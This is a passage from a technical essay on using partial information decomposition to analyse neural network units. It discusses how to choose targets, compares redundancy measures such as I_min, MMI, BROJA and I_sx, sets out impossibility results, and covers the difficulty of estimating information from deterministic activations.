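| x₁ xor x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 bit unique to B |
| Both bits together | 1 | 1 | 2 | Depends on the redundancy measure |

The first three rows hold for any redundancy measure that allows no negative atoms, because the smaller of the two single-unit terms is zero and redundancy cannot exceed it. In the last row, redundancy and synergy are equal but can lie anywhere from 0 to 1 bit.

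The weights, activations and data are the same across the rows, so it makes no sense to call A and B a synergistic pair without naming a target. The probabilities also give no reason to prefer one target over another, because A and B are themselves independent fair bits, and someone who started with them as the basic features would describe x₂ as their exclusive-or.

Pica, Piasini and colleagues (2017), in *Invariant Components of Synergy, Redundancy, and Unique Information among Three Variables*, looked for parts of the decomposition that stay the same when three variables swap the roles of source and target. This could help reconcile a study whose target is the stimulus with one whose target is a neuron. It doesn't help with A and B, because going from x₁ to x₂ brings in a different variable.

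The choice of sources and targets can also reverse a finding about trained networks. Proca and colleagues found that dropout raised the redundancy among hidden neurons in networks that copy one of two input bits. When they used the input bits as the sources instead, dropout lowered both redundancy and synergy, because the networks learned to ignore the irrelevant bit.

### Candidates that need no labels

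Each of the available targets answers a different question:

| Target | Question it answers | Tried with units as sources? |
|---|---|---|
| The input or its reconstruction | How much does the layer preserve, and how far do its units overlap? | Yes |
| The next token | Which units carry information about the coming text? | Apparently not; tried with passages of text as sources |
| The model's own output | Which units affect the model's behaviour, alone or together? | Yes, for ten attention heads on one task |
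| Other units | What do later units receive from these ones? | Yes, in small networks |
| The units' own future | How well does present activity predict what the same units do next? | Yes, in large language models |
| Clusters found in the data | Does the unit separate groups that the data already fall into? | Apparently not with PID |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | Which learned features does the unit carry? | Apparently not |

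The next token can take the place of a human-defined label, since the text itself supplies it. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) decomposes the information that several source passages give about a target sequence of tokens. It uses a language model to measure how much more probable the target becomes when the model can attend to one passage, the other, or both, always compared with the same baseline. It hides a passage by blocking the model's attention to that passage's tokens.

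The same scheme could in principle hide a unit instead of a passage. One drawback is that a unit may matter much later in the text. A neuron that tracks who is speaking might do little to help predict the next word but a lot to help predict a pronoun fifty words later. Another drawback is that a unit can carry information about the next token that the model never uses.

**The model's own output** can take the place of the label, and this target depends on what the model uses. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) studies ten attention heads, components that move information between tokens, in the language model GPT-2. The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The study evaluates all 1,024 combinations of the ten heads and splits their effects into unique, redundant and synergistic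 contributions.

The strongest synergy was between induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, and heads that suppress the repeated name (0.383, with a redundancy of 0.003). The strongest redundancy was between induction heads and heads that detect duplicated tokens (0.226, with no synergy), which suggests that either can replace the other here. Three heads had almost no effect when tested alone but contributed substantially in pairs.

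These scores measure the effects of interventions, so they are not PID atoms in bits. Someone also had to choose the task and decide that "Mary" was the correct answer. Still, the method identifies each head's role in something the model does, which using the whole input in place of the label cannot do.

**Other units.** Proca and colleagues use the next layer as the target, which keeps everything inside the network. But if the next layer Y preserves enough to determine the unit's activation T, the entropy problem returns: H(T|Y) is zero and I(T;Y) = H(T), as with the input. The next layer is therefore an informative target only to the extent that it discards information about the unit. This may be a problem in transformers, where each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it. A researcher can also make one unit the target and its inputs the sources, as with infomorphic neurons,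 but that describes how the unit combines its inputs.

**The units' own future activity** can take the place of the label. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) adopted this target from brain research in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*. They recorded attention heads while language models generated 100-token responses, and decomposed the information that each pair's current activity carries about the pair's later joint activity. The method, integrated information decomposition (ΦID), extends PID to targets made up of several variables.

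The approach needs no labels and works on large models, but it measures persistence and prediction over time, and a head can be predictable simply because the topic of the text changes slowly. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also reduced each head's output to its overall size at each token, so two outputs of the same size that push the model towards opposite answers would look identical.

**Clusters found in the data.** A clustering algorithm can divide the inputs into groups that then serve as classes. inneratom-ai used clusters of tokens in this way to check how selective neurons are, though without a decomposition. The number of clusters partly determines the result. With a single cluster, a unit carries no information about cluster membership. Splitting a cluster never lowers the information and usually raises it, until every input has its own cluster and the information equals the unit's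 entropy. The researcher also has to choose a measure of similarity. If that measure comes from the network's own activations, the most variable units will shape the clusters and then appear good at separating them.

Sparse-autoencoder features are the most natural replacement for a list of concepts, because training produces the list. Bereska and colleagues used these features to count how many a whole layer represents, but that count involves no decomposition and gives no result for a single neuron. No published study appears to decompose one neuron's activity over learned features.

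Such a study could use the neuron from the first section whose activation is h = f₁ − f₂, with both features as independent fair bits. With the neuron as the target and the features as the sources, each feature alone provides half a bit and the two together provide 1.5 bits. So at least half a bit is synergistic. For instance, predicting with certainty that h is 0 requires knowing both features. A neuron that copied f₁ would get 1 bit from f₁ and nothing from f₂. The decomposition would therefore reveal feature mixing without requiring anyone to name either feature.

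The size of the dictionary is one of three obstacles. Another is that an autoencoder computes its features from the layer's activations, so a neuron may share information with a feature partly because it was an input to that feature. Using features from an earlier layer would reduce this circularity. Finally, sparse autoencoders also find features in networks with random weights, so the analysis would need to be repeated on such a network as a control.

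### Searching for the target

Instead of choosing a target beforehand, a researcher can look for the variable that a unit is most informative about. Sharpee, Rust and Bialek (2004), in *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals*, developed a method of this kind for biological neurons, called maximally informative dimensions. It treats each stimulus as a long list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel, and assumes that the neuron's response depends on only a few weighted sums of them. Each set of weights is a direction in the space of stimuli. The search has four steps:

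1. Pick a direction v and compute the weighted sum x = s·v for every stimulus s.
2. Compare the distribution of x over all stimuli with its distribution over the stimuli that made the neuron fire. The information along v is I(v) = Σ p(x|spike) log₂( p(x|spike) / p(x) ).
3. Adjust v to increase I(v) until it stops rising.
4. Compare the result with the total information per spike, which repeated presentations of the same stimuli reveal without any assumption about directions. If there is a gap larger than the sampling error, search for two directions at once, and so on.

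This is the KL divergence that defines the specific information of a class, with the spike in place of the class. Here the search varies the description of the stimulus.

Sharpee and colleagues tested the method on simulated neurons with known preferences. For a neuron tuned to one pattern in patches of photographs, the method used about 50,000 spikes to estimate a direction that had an overlap of 0.92 with the true one, where 1 is perfect. The standard method, which averages the stimuli that precede a spike and corrects for correlations between pixels, reached only 0.14 even with noise-free data. For a simulated auditory neuron, the method found almost the same direction with English speech as with Russian. This is useful because many other descriptions of a neuron change with the dataset.

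High information along a direction doesn't prove that the direction is right, though. In a simulated neuron with two relevant directions, the best single direction captured about 60% of the information per spike. A random direction was likely to capture as much, because nearby pixels in photographs are similar.

The method only partly carries over to artificial networks. An ordinary ReLU neuron depends on one weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, so a search over that layer would only recover weights that the researcher can already read. A search over the original pixels would be more useful, but a neuron in a late layer may depend on far more than a few directions in pixel space.

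Another problem is that, with discrete inputs such as text, almost any direction carries full information about the input if its values are measured finely enough. In the example with A and B, the sum x₁ + 2x₂ has a different value for each of the four possible inputs, so it provides the full bit about A and the full bit about B.

The information bottleneck allows any summary of the input, not just weighted sums. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, look for a compressed version Z of a signal X that keeps as much information as possible about a second variable. If the second variable is a unit's activation T, the aim is to minimise

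I(Z;X) − β I(Z;T).

The number β sets the balance between the first term, which rewards compression, and the second, which rewards keeping information about the unit. At β = 0 every input goes into one group, and as β grows the groups become more detailed. In the best solution, two inputs tend to share a group if they lead to similar distributions of T. An algorithm finds the groups by alternately updating the assignment of inputs and the description of each group.

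For a noisy biological neuron, this produces a list of stimuli that the neuron does not distinguish. For a deterministic unit, the result is less useful, because two inputs lead to the same distribution of T only if they produce the same activation. The coarsest summary that keeps all the information is therefore the activation itself. A neuron with two states yields two groups, the inputs that activate it and those that don't, and lowering β can only blur this division. The bottleneck is more useful when the second variable remains uncertain given the input, such as the next token in a text.

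A search is therefore informative only if it restricts the form of the answer. Maximally informative dimensions permit only weighted sums, and machine-written descriptions permit only short phrases. Without a restriction, the bottleneck returns the unit itself. For a deterministic unit, every completely successful search ends at the same number of bits, H(T), so the useful result is the target it finds. The researcher still chooses the form the target can take, though not the target itself.

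*Partial information decomposition* (2024) connects the two frameworks by defining redundancy as a bottleneck problem. The goal is to extract from the sources the information that best predicts the target, without revealing which source supplied it. The target must still be fixed beforehand.

A search can also favour one kind of answer. Riedl and Rosas describe a score for a summary variable V that a researcher computes from all the units together:

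Ψ = I(V now; V later) − Σ I(each unit now; V later).

Recent work trains a network to find the V with the highest score. Suppose A and B keep their values from one step to the next. Then V = A scores 1 − 1 = 0, while V = A xor B scores 1 − 0 = 1, because neither unit predicts it alone. The search selects variables that can be predicted only from several units together, so it would be circular to use the highest-scoring V as the target in a test of whether the units are synergistic.

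### Whether dependence on the target is a flaw

One reply is that a measure of encoding should depend on the target, since "encodes" always means "encodes for some use". Tishby and colleagues make a version of this argument about relevance. Which information in a speech recording is relevant depends on whether the aim is to transcribe the words or identify the speaker. For written text, checking grammar requires parts of speech, while looking up ambiguous words requires dictionary senses. On this view, the two decompositions of A and B are both correct, because one describes how to find out x₁ and the other how to find out x₂.

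This is a good answer to the charge of inconsistency. It is also a reason to specify what units are redundant or synergistic about when describing them that way. But it gives up part of what a label-free measure was supposed to provide. If the answer depends on the use, someone has to specify the use, and an arbitrary target is no better than an arbitrary list of classes. Tishby and colleagues objected to an older theory of compression on similar grounds, because it required a measure of error that amounted to an arbitrary selection of features.

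Riedl and Rosas recommend choosing the target on theoretical grounds and then checking whether the conclusion holds with a different target. They cite experiments in which ten AI agents had to propose numbers that added up to a hidden total. The analysis used three targets: the joint future of pairs of agents, the group's error, and the main axis of variation in the agents' behaviour. Such checks are worthwhile, but all three targets derive from the same agents' guesses, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among unrelated targets would be. A and B also show that two analyses can reach different verdicts without either being wrong.

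The reply is most convincing when the use in question is one the network makes of the pair. If a later unit reads A and ignores B, it extracts x₁ from the pair. If it computes A xor B, it extracts x₂, and the synergy matters to the computation. A researcher can tell these cases apart without a list of concepts by silencing A or B and observing the later unit. For explaining what a network does, later units and the model's output are therefore better reference points than the whole input or arbitrary clusters. However, several later units may use the same pair differently, and the pair then has several correct decompositions.

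## Which definition of redundancy to use

Even after a researcher has picked the units and the target, PID has one more unknown than it has equations, so it needs a definition of redundancy. For the rotated neurons n₁ and n₂ from the first section, for example, the redundancy about f₁ could be anything from zero to half a bit. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 proposed definitions and find no consensus on which is best.

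Part of the reason is that after Williams and Beer published a redundancy measure with the framework in 2010, critics quickly found examples where its results looked wrong. They restated their objections as properties that a good measure should have, and designed new measures that had them. But some of the properties contradict one another, so a measure that meets one objection is often open to another. Liardi and colleagues checked 19 measures against about twenty properties and found that each measure had between five and 16 of them.

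### Four definitions

Williams and Beer's measure, I_min, starts from the specific information D(y), which Amjad and colleagues computed for each class. Here y is one value of the target, and D₁(y) and D₂(y) are the amounts that the two sources give about it. I_min takes the smaller amount for each y and averages the results:

I_min = Σ p(y) min( D₁(y), D₂(y) ).

The idea is that both sources provide at least this much about each value of the target.

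Minimum mutual information (MMI) averages first and takes the minimum afterwards:

MMI = min( I(X₁;Y), I(X₂;Y) ).

This is the largest redundancy that leaves no negative atoms. Using it means assuming that the more informative source already contains everything the other provides.

BROJA, named after the initials of its five authors, comes from decision theory. Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying unique information*, imagine someone who has to choose an action whose reward depends on Y, and who can look at either X₁ or X₂. X₁ has unique information if there is at least one such decision where looking at X₁ earns a higher reward on average. Whether such a decision exists depends on how each source relates to the target, but not on how the sources relate to each other. Bertschinger and colleagues therefore require the amount of unique information to depend only on p(x₁,y)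 and p(x₂,y), and define

U₁ = min I_Q(X₁;Y|X₂),

where the minimum runs over every distribution Q that has the same p(x₁,y) and p(x₂,y) as the data. The redundancy is then the largest co-information of any such Q.

The argument is weakest where it moves from whether unique information exists to how much of it there is. Bertschinger and colleagues acknowledge that the decision problems settle only whether it exists, and *Capturing and Interpreting Unique Information* (2023) makes the same point about every measure with this motivation. *On extractable shared information* (2017) notes that most decompositions proposed by then met the requirement about p(x₁,y) and p(x₂,y), but Liardi and colleagues report that later work found violations of that requirement in a broader class of games.

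Shared exclusions, or I_sx, begins with single outcomes. Makkeh, Gutknecht and Wibral (2020), in *Introducing a differentiable measure of pointwise shared information*, consider what two observers have in common when one sees X₁ = x₁ and the other sees X₂ = x₂. Each of them knows that the statement "X₁ = x₁ or X₂ = x₂" is true. The redundant information about the actual target value y is whatever that statement reveals:

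i_sx = log₂( p(y | X₁ = x₁ or X₂ = x₂) / p(y) ).

I_sx measures redundancy as the information about the target given by the statement "the first source has its observed value or the second source does", averaged over all outcomes. This statement excludes only the possibilities that both observations exclude, which is why the measure is called "shared exclusions". I_sx also varies smoothly with the probabilities, as infomorphic neurons require.

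*A Novel Approach to the Partial Information Decomposition* (Kolchinsky, 2019) also bases its measure on decision problems, but it defines redundancy separately from the combined information of the sources, so the parts need not add up to the total. *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices* (Finn and Lizier, 2018) splits the information in each outcome into a helpful part and a misleading part, takes the smallest value of each across the sources, and subtracts the misleading value from the helpful one.

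### The two-bit copy

The standard test case has two independent fair bits as the sources and the pair of them as the target, so Y = (X₁, X₂). The co-information is zero, so redundancy equals synergy, but the four measures disagree about how large both are:

- **I_min gives 1 bit.** Whatever the pair turns out to be, each source gives 1 bit of specific information about it, so the minimum is always 1.
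- **MMI gives 1 bit**, because each source has 1 bit of mutual information with the target.
- **BROJA gives 0.** The target contains both bits, so fixing how each source relates to the target fixes the whole distribution. The only permitted Q is the real one, and its co-information is zero.
- **I_sx gives 0.415 bits.** If both bits are 0, the statement "X₁ = 0 or X₂ = 0" excludes one of the four equally likely pairs. The probability of the actual pair rises from 1/4 to 1/3, and log₂(4/3) = 0.415. The other three outcomes give the same value.

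Many researchers find the answer of 1 bit unacceptable. Harder and colleagues objected that the two sources reveal different things, while I_min reflects only that they reveal equal amounts. They proposed the identity property, which says that when the target is the pair of sources, the redundancy should equal the mutual information between them, which is zero here. MMI has the same fault as I_min. Both measures also assign 1 bit of synergy to two neurons that copy separate bits.

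An answer above zero is easier to defend if we rename the four pairs A, B, C and D. One source then shows whether the target is in {A, B} or {C, D}, and the other shows whether it is in {A, C} or {B, D}. When the target is A, an observer of either source knows that it isn't D. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* that the identity property need not hold if redundancy means this kind of shared knowledge.

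### Negative redundancy

For the exclusive-or, every measure without negative atoms gives zero redundancy and 1 bit of synergy. Under I_sx, the redundancy is −0.585 bits.

Suppose both sources are 0, so the target is 0. The statement "X₁ = 0 or X₂ = 0" leaves three equally likely pairs, (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0), and only (0,0) gives a target of 0. The probability of the correct target therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/3, so the redundancy is log₂(2/3) = −0.585 bits. Every other outcome gives the same value. Since each source provides 0 bits by itself, its unique information is 0 − (−0.585) = 0.585 bits, which leaves 0.415 bits of synergy.

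The defence of negative values is that they measure misinformation. In ordinary information theory, information about a single outcome can also be negative. A neuron that usually signals French might be active on an English passage that quotes Voltaire, which makes English look less likely. Mutual information between two variables is never negative on average, but the information that two observers share has no such guarantee. Matthias and colleagues point out that I_sx splits into an informative part and a misinformative part, neither of which is negative. In the exclusive-or these are 0.415 and 1 bit. In the two-bit copy they are 0.415 and 0 bits, because the shared statement is never misleading.

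This is coherent, but it changes what "unique" means. A neuron whose activity is independent of the class now has 0.585 bits of unique information about it, which only offsets the misinformation from the shared statement. Anyone searching for neurons that encode a class by themselves would also have to check the ordinary mutual information. The synergy depends on how many activation levels the neurons have. Ehrlich and colleagues, who used I_sx, reported a representational complexity of 1.89 for an exclusive-or of neurons with eight levels, but it would be 1.42 with two.

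### What happens to a claim about one neuron

Consider a neuron that is active on the half of all passages that are in French, and another that is active on the tenth that are about law. If language and topic are independent and the target is the pair of them, the French neuron provides 1 bit, the law neuron provides 0.47 bits, and together they provide 1.47. The four measures then give:

| Measure | Redundancy (equal to synergy here) | Unique to French neuron | Unique to law neuron |
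|---|---|---|---|
| I_min | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| MMI | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0 |
| BROJA | 0 | 1 | 0.47 |
| I_sx | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.32 |

Under MMI, the law neuron in the example has no unique information, even though no other neuron responds to law. MMI defines redundancy as the smaller of the two sources' mutual informations with the target, so subtracting redundancy from that smaller value always leaves zero. Finding that a neuron has no unique information under MMI therefore only means that the other source has at least as much information about the target.

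BROJA gives the intuitive answer here, but it does less well on the rotated neurons, only one of which is informative about f₁ on any given input. Finn and Lizier analysed the same distribution under different labels and argued that the redundancy must be zero, because the two sources are never informative at the same time. I_sx also gives zero redundancy, so each neuron has half a bit of unique information. I_min, MMI and BROJA all give half a bit of redundancy, half a bit of synergy and no unique information.

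BROJA's result is reasonable by its own definition, because each neuron reveals f₁ on half of the inputs, so someone who can look at only one neuron would do equally well with either. Finn and Lizier's measure depends on whether the neurons are informative on the same inputs. The conditional mutual information I(n₁;f₁|n₂) is half a bit in both cases, and the measures differ only in whether they count that half bit as unique or synergistic.

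| Sources and target | I_min | MMI | BROJA | I_sx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of a fair bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two-bit copy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.415 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.585 |
| Rotated neurons, target f₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

### Gaussian activations

Much of this disagreement disappears when the sources and the target are jointly Gaussian and the target is a single number. Barrett proved that, in this case, every non-negative measure whose redundancy depends only on p(x₁,y) and p(x₂,y) equals MMI. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026) shows why this happens for BROJA.

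If two units' activations have correlations of 0.6 and 0.4 with the target, they provide 0.32 and 0.13 bits about it, since a Gaussian pair with correlation r shares −½ log₂(1 − r²) bits. In one Gaussian distribution with these correlations, the correlation between the units is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. The weaker unit is then a noisy copy of the stronger one and adds no information about the target. BROJA considers every distribution with the same relationship between each unit and the target, including this one, so it assigns all 0.13 bits to redundancy even if the units are actually independent of each other.

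Agreement between I_min, BROJA and MMI on Gaussian data therefore doesn't independently confirm a result. This matters for the studies that apply MMI to language models. A measure that depends on more than the source–target relationships can give a different answer. For the same two units, the dependency-constraint measure I_dep gives 0.043 bits of redundancy over much of the range of possible correlations between them. The weaker unit would then have about 0.08 bits of unique information instead of none. The equivalence also requires the target to be a single number, so it doesn't cover joint targets such as the future activity of two attention heads.

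### Properties that cannot all hold

Rauh and colleagues proved in 2014 that no redundancy measure can meet everyone's requirements, at least when there are three or more sources. In their counterexample, sources X₁ and X₂ are independent fair bits, source X₃ is their exclusive-or, and the target consists of all three sources.

Any two of the sources determine the third, so the target contains only 2 bits. Each source provides 1 bit about it. Without any overlap, the three sources would provide 3 bits, so if no atom is negative, at least one pair of sources must have nonzero redundancy. But any two sources are independent, and the target is a relabelling of that pair, so by the identity property every pair has zero redundancy, which is a contradiction. Matthias and colleagues show that the proof needs the identity property only for independent sources, and that it relies on an assumption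 Rauh and colleagues had not stated, that relabelling the target leaves the atoms unchanged.

One could respond by giving up the identity property, which was always controversial. The main theorem of Matthias and colleagues, from December 2025, is harder to avoid because it involves only extensions of properties that mutual information already has:

1. No atom is negative.
2. Redundancy obeys a chain rule for targets with two parts: R(Y₁,Y₂) = R(Y₁) + R(Y₂|Y₁). The last term is the redundancy about Y₂ for each fixed value of Y₁, averaged over those values.
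3. Re-encoding a variable by renaming its values leaves the atoms unchanged.

They prove that no measure can have all three, even with only two sources. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair bits, let Z be their exclusive-or, and let the target consist of X₁ and Z.

The first term, the redundancy about X₁, is zero because the source X₂ has no information about X₁. Once X₁ is known, the source X₁ is a constant and provides no information about Z, so the second term is also zero and the total is 0 bits.

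The calculation can also take the two parts in the opposite order, starting with Z. Neither source alone has any information about Z, so the redundancy about Z is zero. Once Z is known, X₁ and X₂ determine each other, so each source fully determines X₁, which adds 1 bit of redundancy for a total of 1 bit. The two calculations differ only in the order of the target's parts, so a measure with properties 1 and 3 breaks the chain rule.

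A measure can have any two of these properties. I_min and BROJA violate the chain rule, while Finn and Lizier's measure and I_sx violate non-negativity. Matthias and colleagues also construct a measure that satisfies both, but its values depend on the order in which the parts of the target are listed.

Allowing negative atoms creates another problem. The proof still works if two much weaker conditions replace non-negativity: redundancy is zero when one source has no information about the target, and it equals all the target's information when each of two sources alone determines the target. I_sx violates the first condition when the target is the exclusive-or of the sources. Finn and Lizier's measure violates it when the target is a copy of X₁ and X₂ is an unrelated coin flip, because it assigns the two sources a full bit of redundancy.

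Liardi and colleagues independently derived a closely related result, that the chain rule conflicts with Williams and Beer's original axioms, one of which is that adding a source can never increase redundancy. They explain that redundancy is a relationship between sources, and fixing part of the target can change that relationship completely. In the example, fixing Z turns two independent bits into copies of each other. This matters in practice when the target has several parts, such as the state of the next layer. Under I_min, MMI or BROJA, decomposing what two units carry about a passage's language, and then what they carry about its topic given the language, may give a different total from starting with the topic.

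### Why relabelling is a problem for feature mixing

All 19 measures in the review are unchanged by re-encoding, and Matthias and colleagues consider this the hardest property to give up. For example, uncertainty about tomorrow's temperature should not depend on whether the forecast is in Celsius or Fahrenheit. But this invariance is a serious problem for anyone who wants to detect feature mixing.

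A unit might have four activation levels, one for each season in which a story can be set. A unit in another network might also have four, one for each combination of whether the story is in French and whether it rhymes, two unrelated properties that each hold half the time. Most people would say that the French-and-rhyme unit mixes features and the season unit doesn't. But each unit's activation identifies which of four equally likely values its target has. Renaming winter as "French and rhyming", spring as "French without rhyme", and so on makes the two tables of probabilities identical. A measure unaffected by relabelling must therefore give the same result for both units.

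Even when two units are considered at once, the probabilities give no reason to treat "French" as a more natural category than "winter or spring". One unit might be active in winter and spring and another in winter and summer, or one might detect French and the other rhyme. Both pairs are two-bit copies, so they have the same redundancy, unique information and synergy under every one of these measures.

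Liardi and colleagues describe Chicharro's proposal to give up invariance for the target, so that redundancy can depend on what the target consists of. This could distinguish the two cases, but a researcher would first have to state that the target consists of language and rhyme, which amounts to supplying the labels.

The difficulty is smaller when features are separate sources and the unit is the target, as in the earlier example of the neuron h = f₁ − f₂. Re-encoding can rename the values of each source but can't mix the two sources together, so PID can find that h depends on f₁ and f₂ jointly, with at least half a bit of synergy. However, this result depends on the choice of features, and PID can't determine which set is the right one. Suppose a sparse autoencoder had found f₁ and g instead, where g is the exclusive-or of f₁ and f₂. If f₁ and f₂ are independent fair coin flips, so are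 f₁ and g. Then f₁ provides half a bit about h, g provides a full bit, and the two together provide 1.5 bits, so there need not be any synergy.

### Choosing a measure to fit the question

Liardi and colleagues advise researchers to decide what they need the atoms to mean and then choose accordingly:

| Requirement | Measures that meet it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sources share nothing in the two-bit copy | BROJA | Works for only two sources |
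| No negative atoms, for any number of sources | I_min, MMI | Count equal amounts as the same information |
| A chain rule for targets with several parts | I_sx, Finn and Lizier | Negative atoms |
| Smooth enough to train a network on | I_sx | Negative atoms |

For noisy data, they also recommend a measure that changes only slightly when the probabilities change slightly. All four measures defined above have this property, though Kolchinsky's lacks it.

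This is sensible advice, and it removes some of the apparent conflict. BROJA and I_sx give different results for the rotated neurons because BROJA compares how useful the neurons are, while I_sx compares what they reveal on each input. But researchers should choose a measure before they see the results, because with 19 available, at least one will often support whatever they hoped to find.

*On the Structure of Information* (Gottwald and Braun, 2024) takes a more radical approach and drops the equations that make the atoms add up. It defines redundancy as the common knowledge of two observers, meaning what both know, both know that the other knows, and so on. Synergy is what a joint observation adds to everything the two observers learn separately. The remainder splits into unique contributions that depend on which source is observed first. Gottwald and Braun argue that ordinary PID is wrong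 to use one number for a source's unique information both before and after someone has observed the other source.

In the two-bit copy, this gives the intuitive answer of zero redundancy and zero synergy. Two units that copy the same bit have 1 bit of common knowledge, but if each occasionally makes an independent error, observing one no longer reveals anything about the other with certainty, and the redundancy falls to zero. Real activations are rarely exact copies, so this definition would miss most of the duplication that a researcher cares about. Matthias and colleagues object more generally to such approaches because a source's information is either also in the other source or not, so if redundant and unique information don't add up to the total, at least one of them is misnamed.

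### What survives a change of measure

A researcher can also report only what every non-negative measure agrees on. Van Santen and colleagues show that, for two sources, all such measures differ in a single number, which they call the overlap, δ:

R = max(0, co-information) + δ

S = max(0, −co-information) + δ

Each added bit of overlap raises both redundancy and synergy by one bit and lowers each source's unique information by one bit. The overlap must be between zero and the smallest of I(X₁;Y), I(X₂;Y), I(X₁;Y|X₂) and I(X₂;Y|X₁), inclusive. MMI always has the largest possible overlap. Zero overlap corresponds to an information-theoretic version of Hi-Fi, a method for ranking the importance of features. BROJA's overlap lies between these two, and I_min's lies between BROJA's and MMI's.

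The overlap between the French and law neurons can be anything from 0 to 0.47 bits. The French neuron therefore has at least 0.53 bits of unique information under every non-negative measure. This bound is the difference between the two neurons' mutual informations, and Tokui and Sato used the same bound for disentanglement. The law neuron's unique information can be anything from 0 to 0.47 bits. In general, the unique information in the weaker of two sources depends on the measure. Negative co-information implies that there is some synergy, and positive co-information that there is some redundancy.

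Claims that two units are both redundant and synergistic are much less secure. Van Santen and colleagues generated 800 random distributions and found that BROJA reported both redundancy and synergy in 91–100% of them, depending on the type of distribution. Finding both with BROJA therefore provides very little information on its own. Measures that allow negative atoms produced at least one negative atom in 26–97% of cases.

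The cautious choice of measure depends on the claim. Zero overlap gives the least synergy, so it is conservative for claiming that two neurons have a joint code. But it also gives the most unique information, so a researcher who claims that a neuron holds information no other neuron has should use MMI, which gives the least. If the claim holds under MMI, it holds under every other non-negative measure.

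Reporting only the guaranteed minimum can hide redundancy and synergy. Suppose each of two neurons holds a copy of the same bit and one input to an exclusive-or, and the target contains the copied bit and the result of the exclusive-or. The bit of redundancy and the bit of synergy cancel in the co-information, so the zero-overlap measure reports neither. To detect such cases, Van Santen and colleagues propose constructing the most random distribution that has the same relationships between every pair of variables as the data, and comparing its co-information with that of the data. In this example, the constructed distribution has a co-information of +1 and the data has 0, which reveals a bit of redundancy in the pairwise relationships and a bit of synergy that exists only among all three variables. A standard likelihood-ratio test can check whether that three-way part is more than sampling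 noise. Gaussian variables have no three-way part, so the comparison adds nothing to the co-information for them.

With three or more sources, MMI still gives the smallest unique information that any non-negative decomposition allows, and Hi-Fi the largest. But it is often impossible for every pair of sources, or of groups of sources, to have zero overlap at once. It was impossible in 21–100% of the random distributions with three or four sources, depending on how Van Santen and colleagues generated them. A researcher who computes the minimum redundancy and synergy separately for each pair of units in a layer can therefore get values that no single non-negative decomposition of the layer could produce.

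## Whether the quantities can be estimated from activations

Once the units, the target and the redundancy measure are chosen, the joint probability distribution of the units and the target determines every atom. Researchers don't know this distribution for a trained network and have to estimate it from a finite recording of activations. This is hard even for ordinary mutual information, and PID adds further difficulties.

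### Networks without randomness

In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby plotted how much information each layer of a network held about the network's input against how much it held about the label. They called this plot the information plane. During one phase of training, the layers appeared to compress the input, losing information about it. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby computed these values by sorting the activations into bins.

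According to Ehrlich and colleagues, Saxe and colleagues and *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2019) showed that the binned values were not estimates of the network's mutual information. In a network without internal randomness, the true mutual information between the input and a layer is infinite for continuous inputs. For a dataset of 60,000 different images, it is log₂ 60,000, or 15.9 bits, in every layer, both before and after training. Each layer's information about ten equally common labels also stays at 3.3 bits.

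Decomposing these values would be just as uninformative. If a neuron's activation is different for every image, that activation alone determines the label, and the same is true of every other neuron like it. The PID equations then assign all 3.3 bits to redundancy under any measure without negative atoms, whatever the network has learned.

Binning produces finite values that change during training, but they depend on the choice of bins. As *Information Bottleneck* (2021) points out, d neurons with m bins each can hold at most d log₂ m bits. That limit is 6 bits for two neurons with eight bins each, but 4,096 bits for 4,096 neurons with only two bins each. The second limit is far more than the entropy of any dataset, so a wide layer can still identify almost every input. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) illustrates the opposite failure, in which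 the bins are wider than the gaps between clusters of activations, so most inputs fall into one bin and the estimates drop almost to zero. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) instead fits the bins to each layer's activity, and reports that fixed bins consistently underestimate compression. Binned values do track how tightly the activations cluster, so they may still be useful for measuring that.

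Goldfeld and colleagues' remedy is to add Gaussian noise to every activation. The noise has to be part of the network's operation, so that later layers receive the noisy values and the information really is lost. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) contrasts this with studies that added noise only when measuring, and reports that noisy networks are a reasonable proxy for the ordinary kind. The amount of noise still determines the answer. If an activation is Gaussian, it carries

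½ log₂(1 + signal variance / noise variance)

bits. That is 3.3 bits when the signal's standard deviation is ten times the noise's, and 6.6 bits when it is a hundred times. The measured quantity is the information that survives a chosen level of noise.

Ehrlich and colleagues restrict activations to a few levels, which also makes the mutual information finite and, for a fixed dataset, exactly computable, but the results describe a network built for the purpose. Activations in an ordinary network also take finitely many values, since a 16-bit number can take only 65,536, but these are still fine enough to distinguish nearly all inputs. The method is awkward for activation functions with no upper limit, such as ReLU, which is why they restricted only the last layers of their photograph classifier.

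A third remedy limits the observer and leaves the network alone. Xu and colleagues defined usable information in 2019 as

I_V(T→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|T),

where H_V(Y|T) is the lowest average surprise about Y that any predictor in a permitted family V can reach after seeing the activations T, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can reach without them. If V contains only linear predictors, a layer has usable information about the label only to the extent that a linear predictor can extract it.

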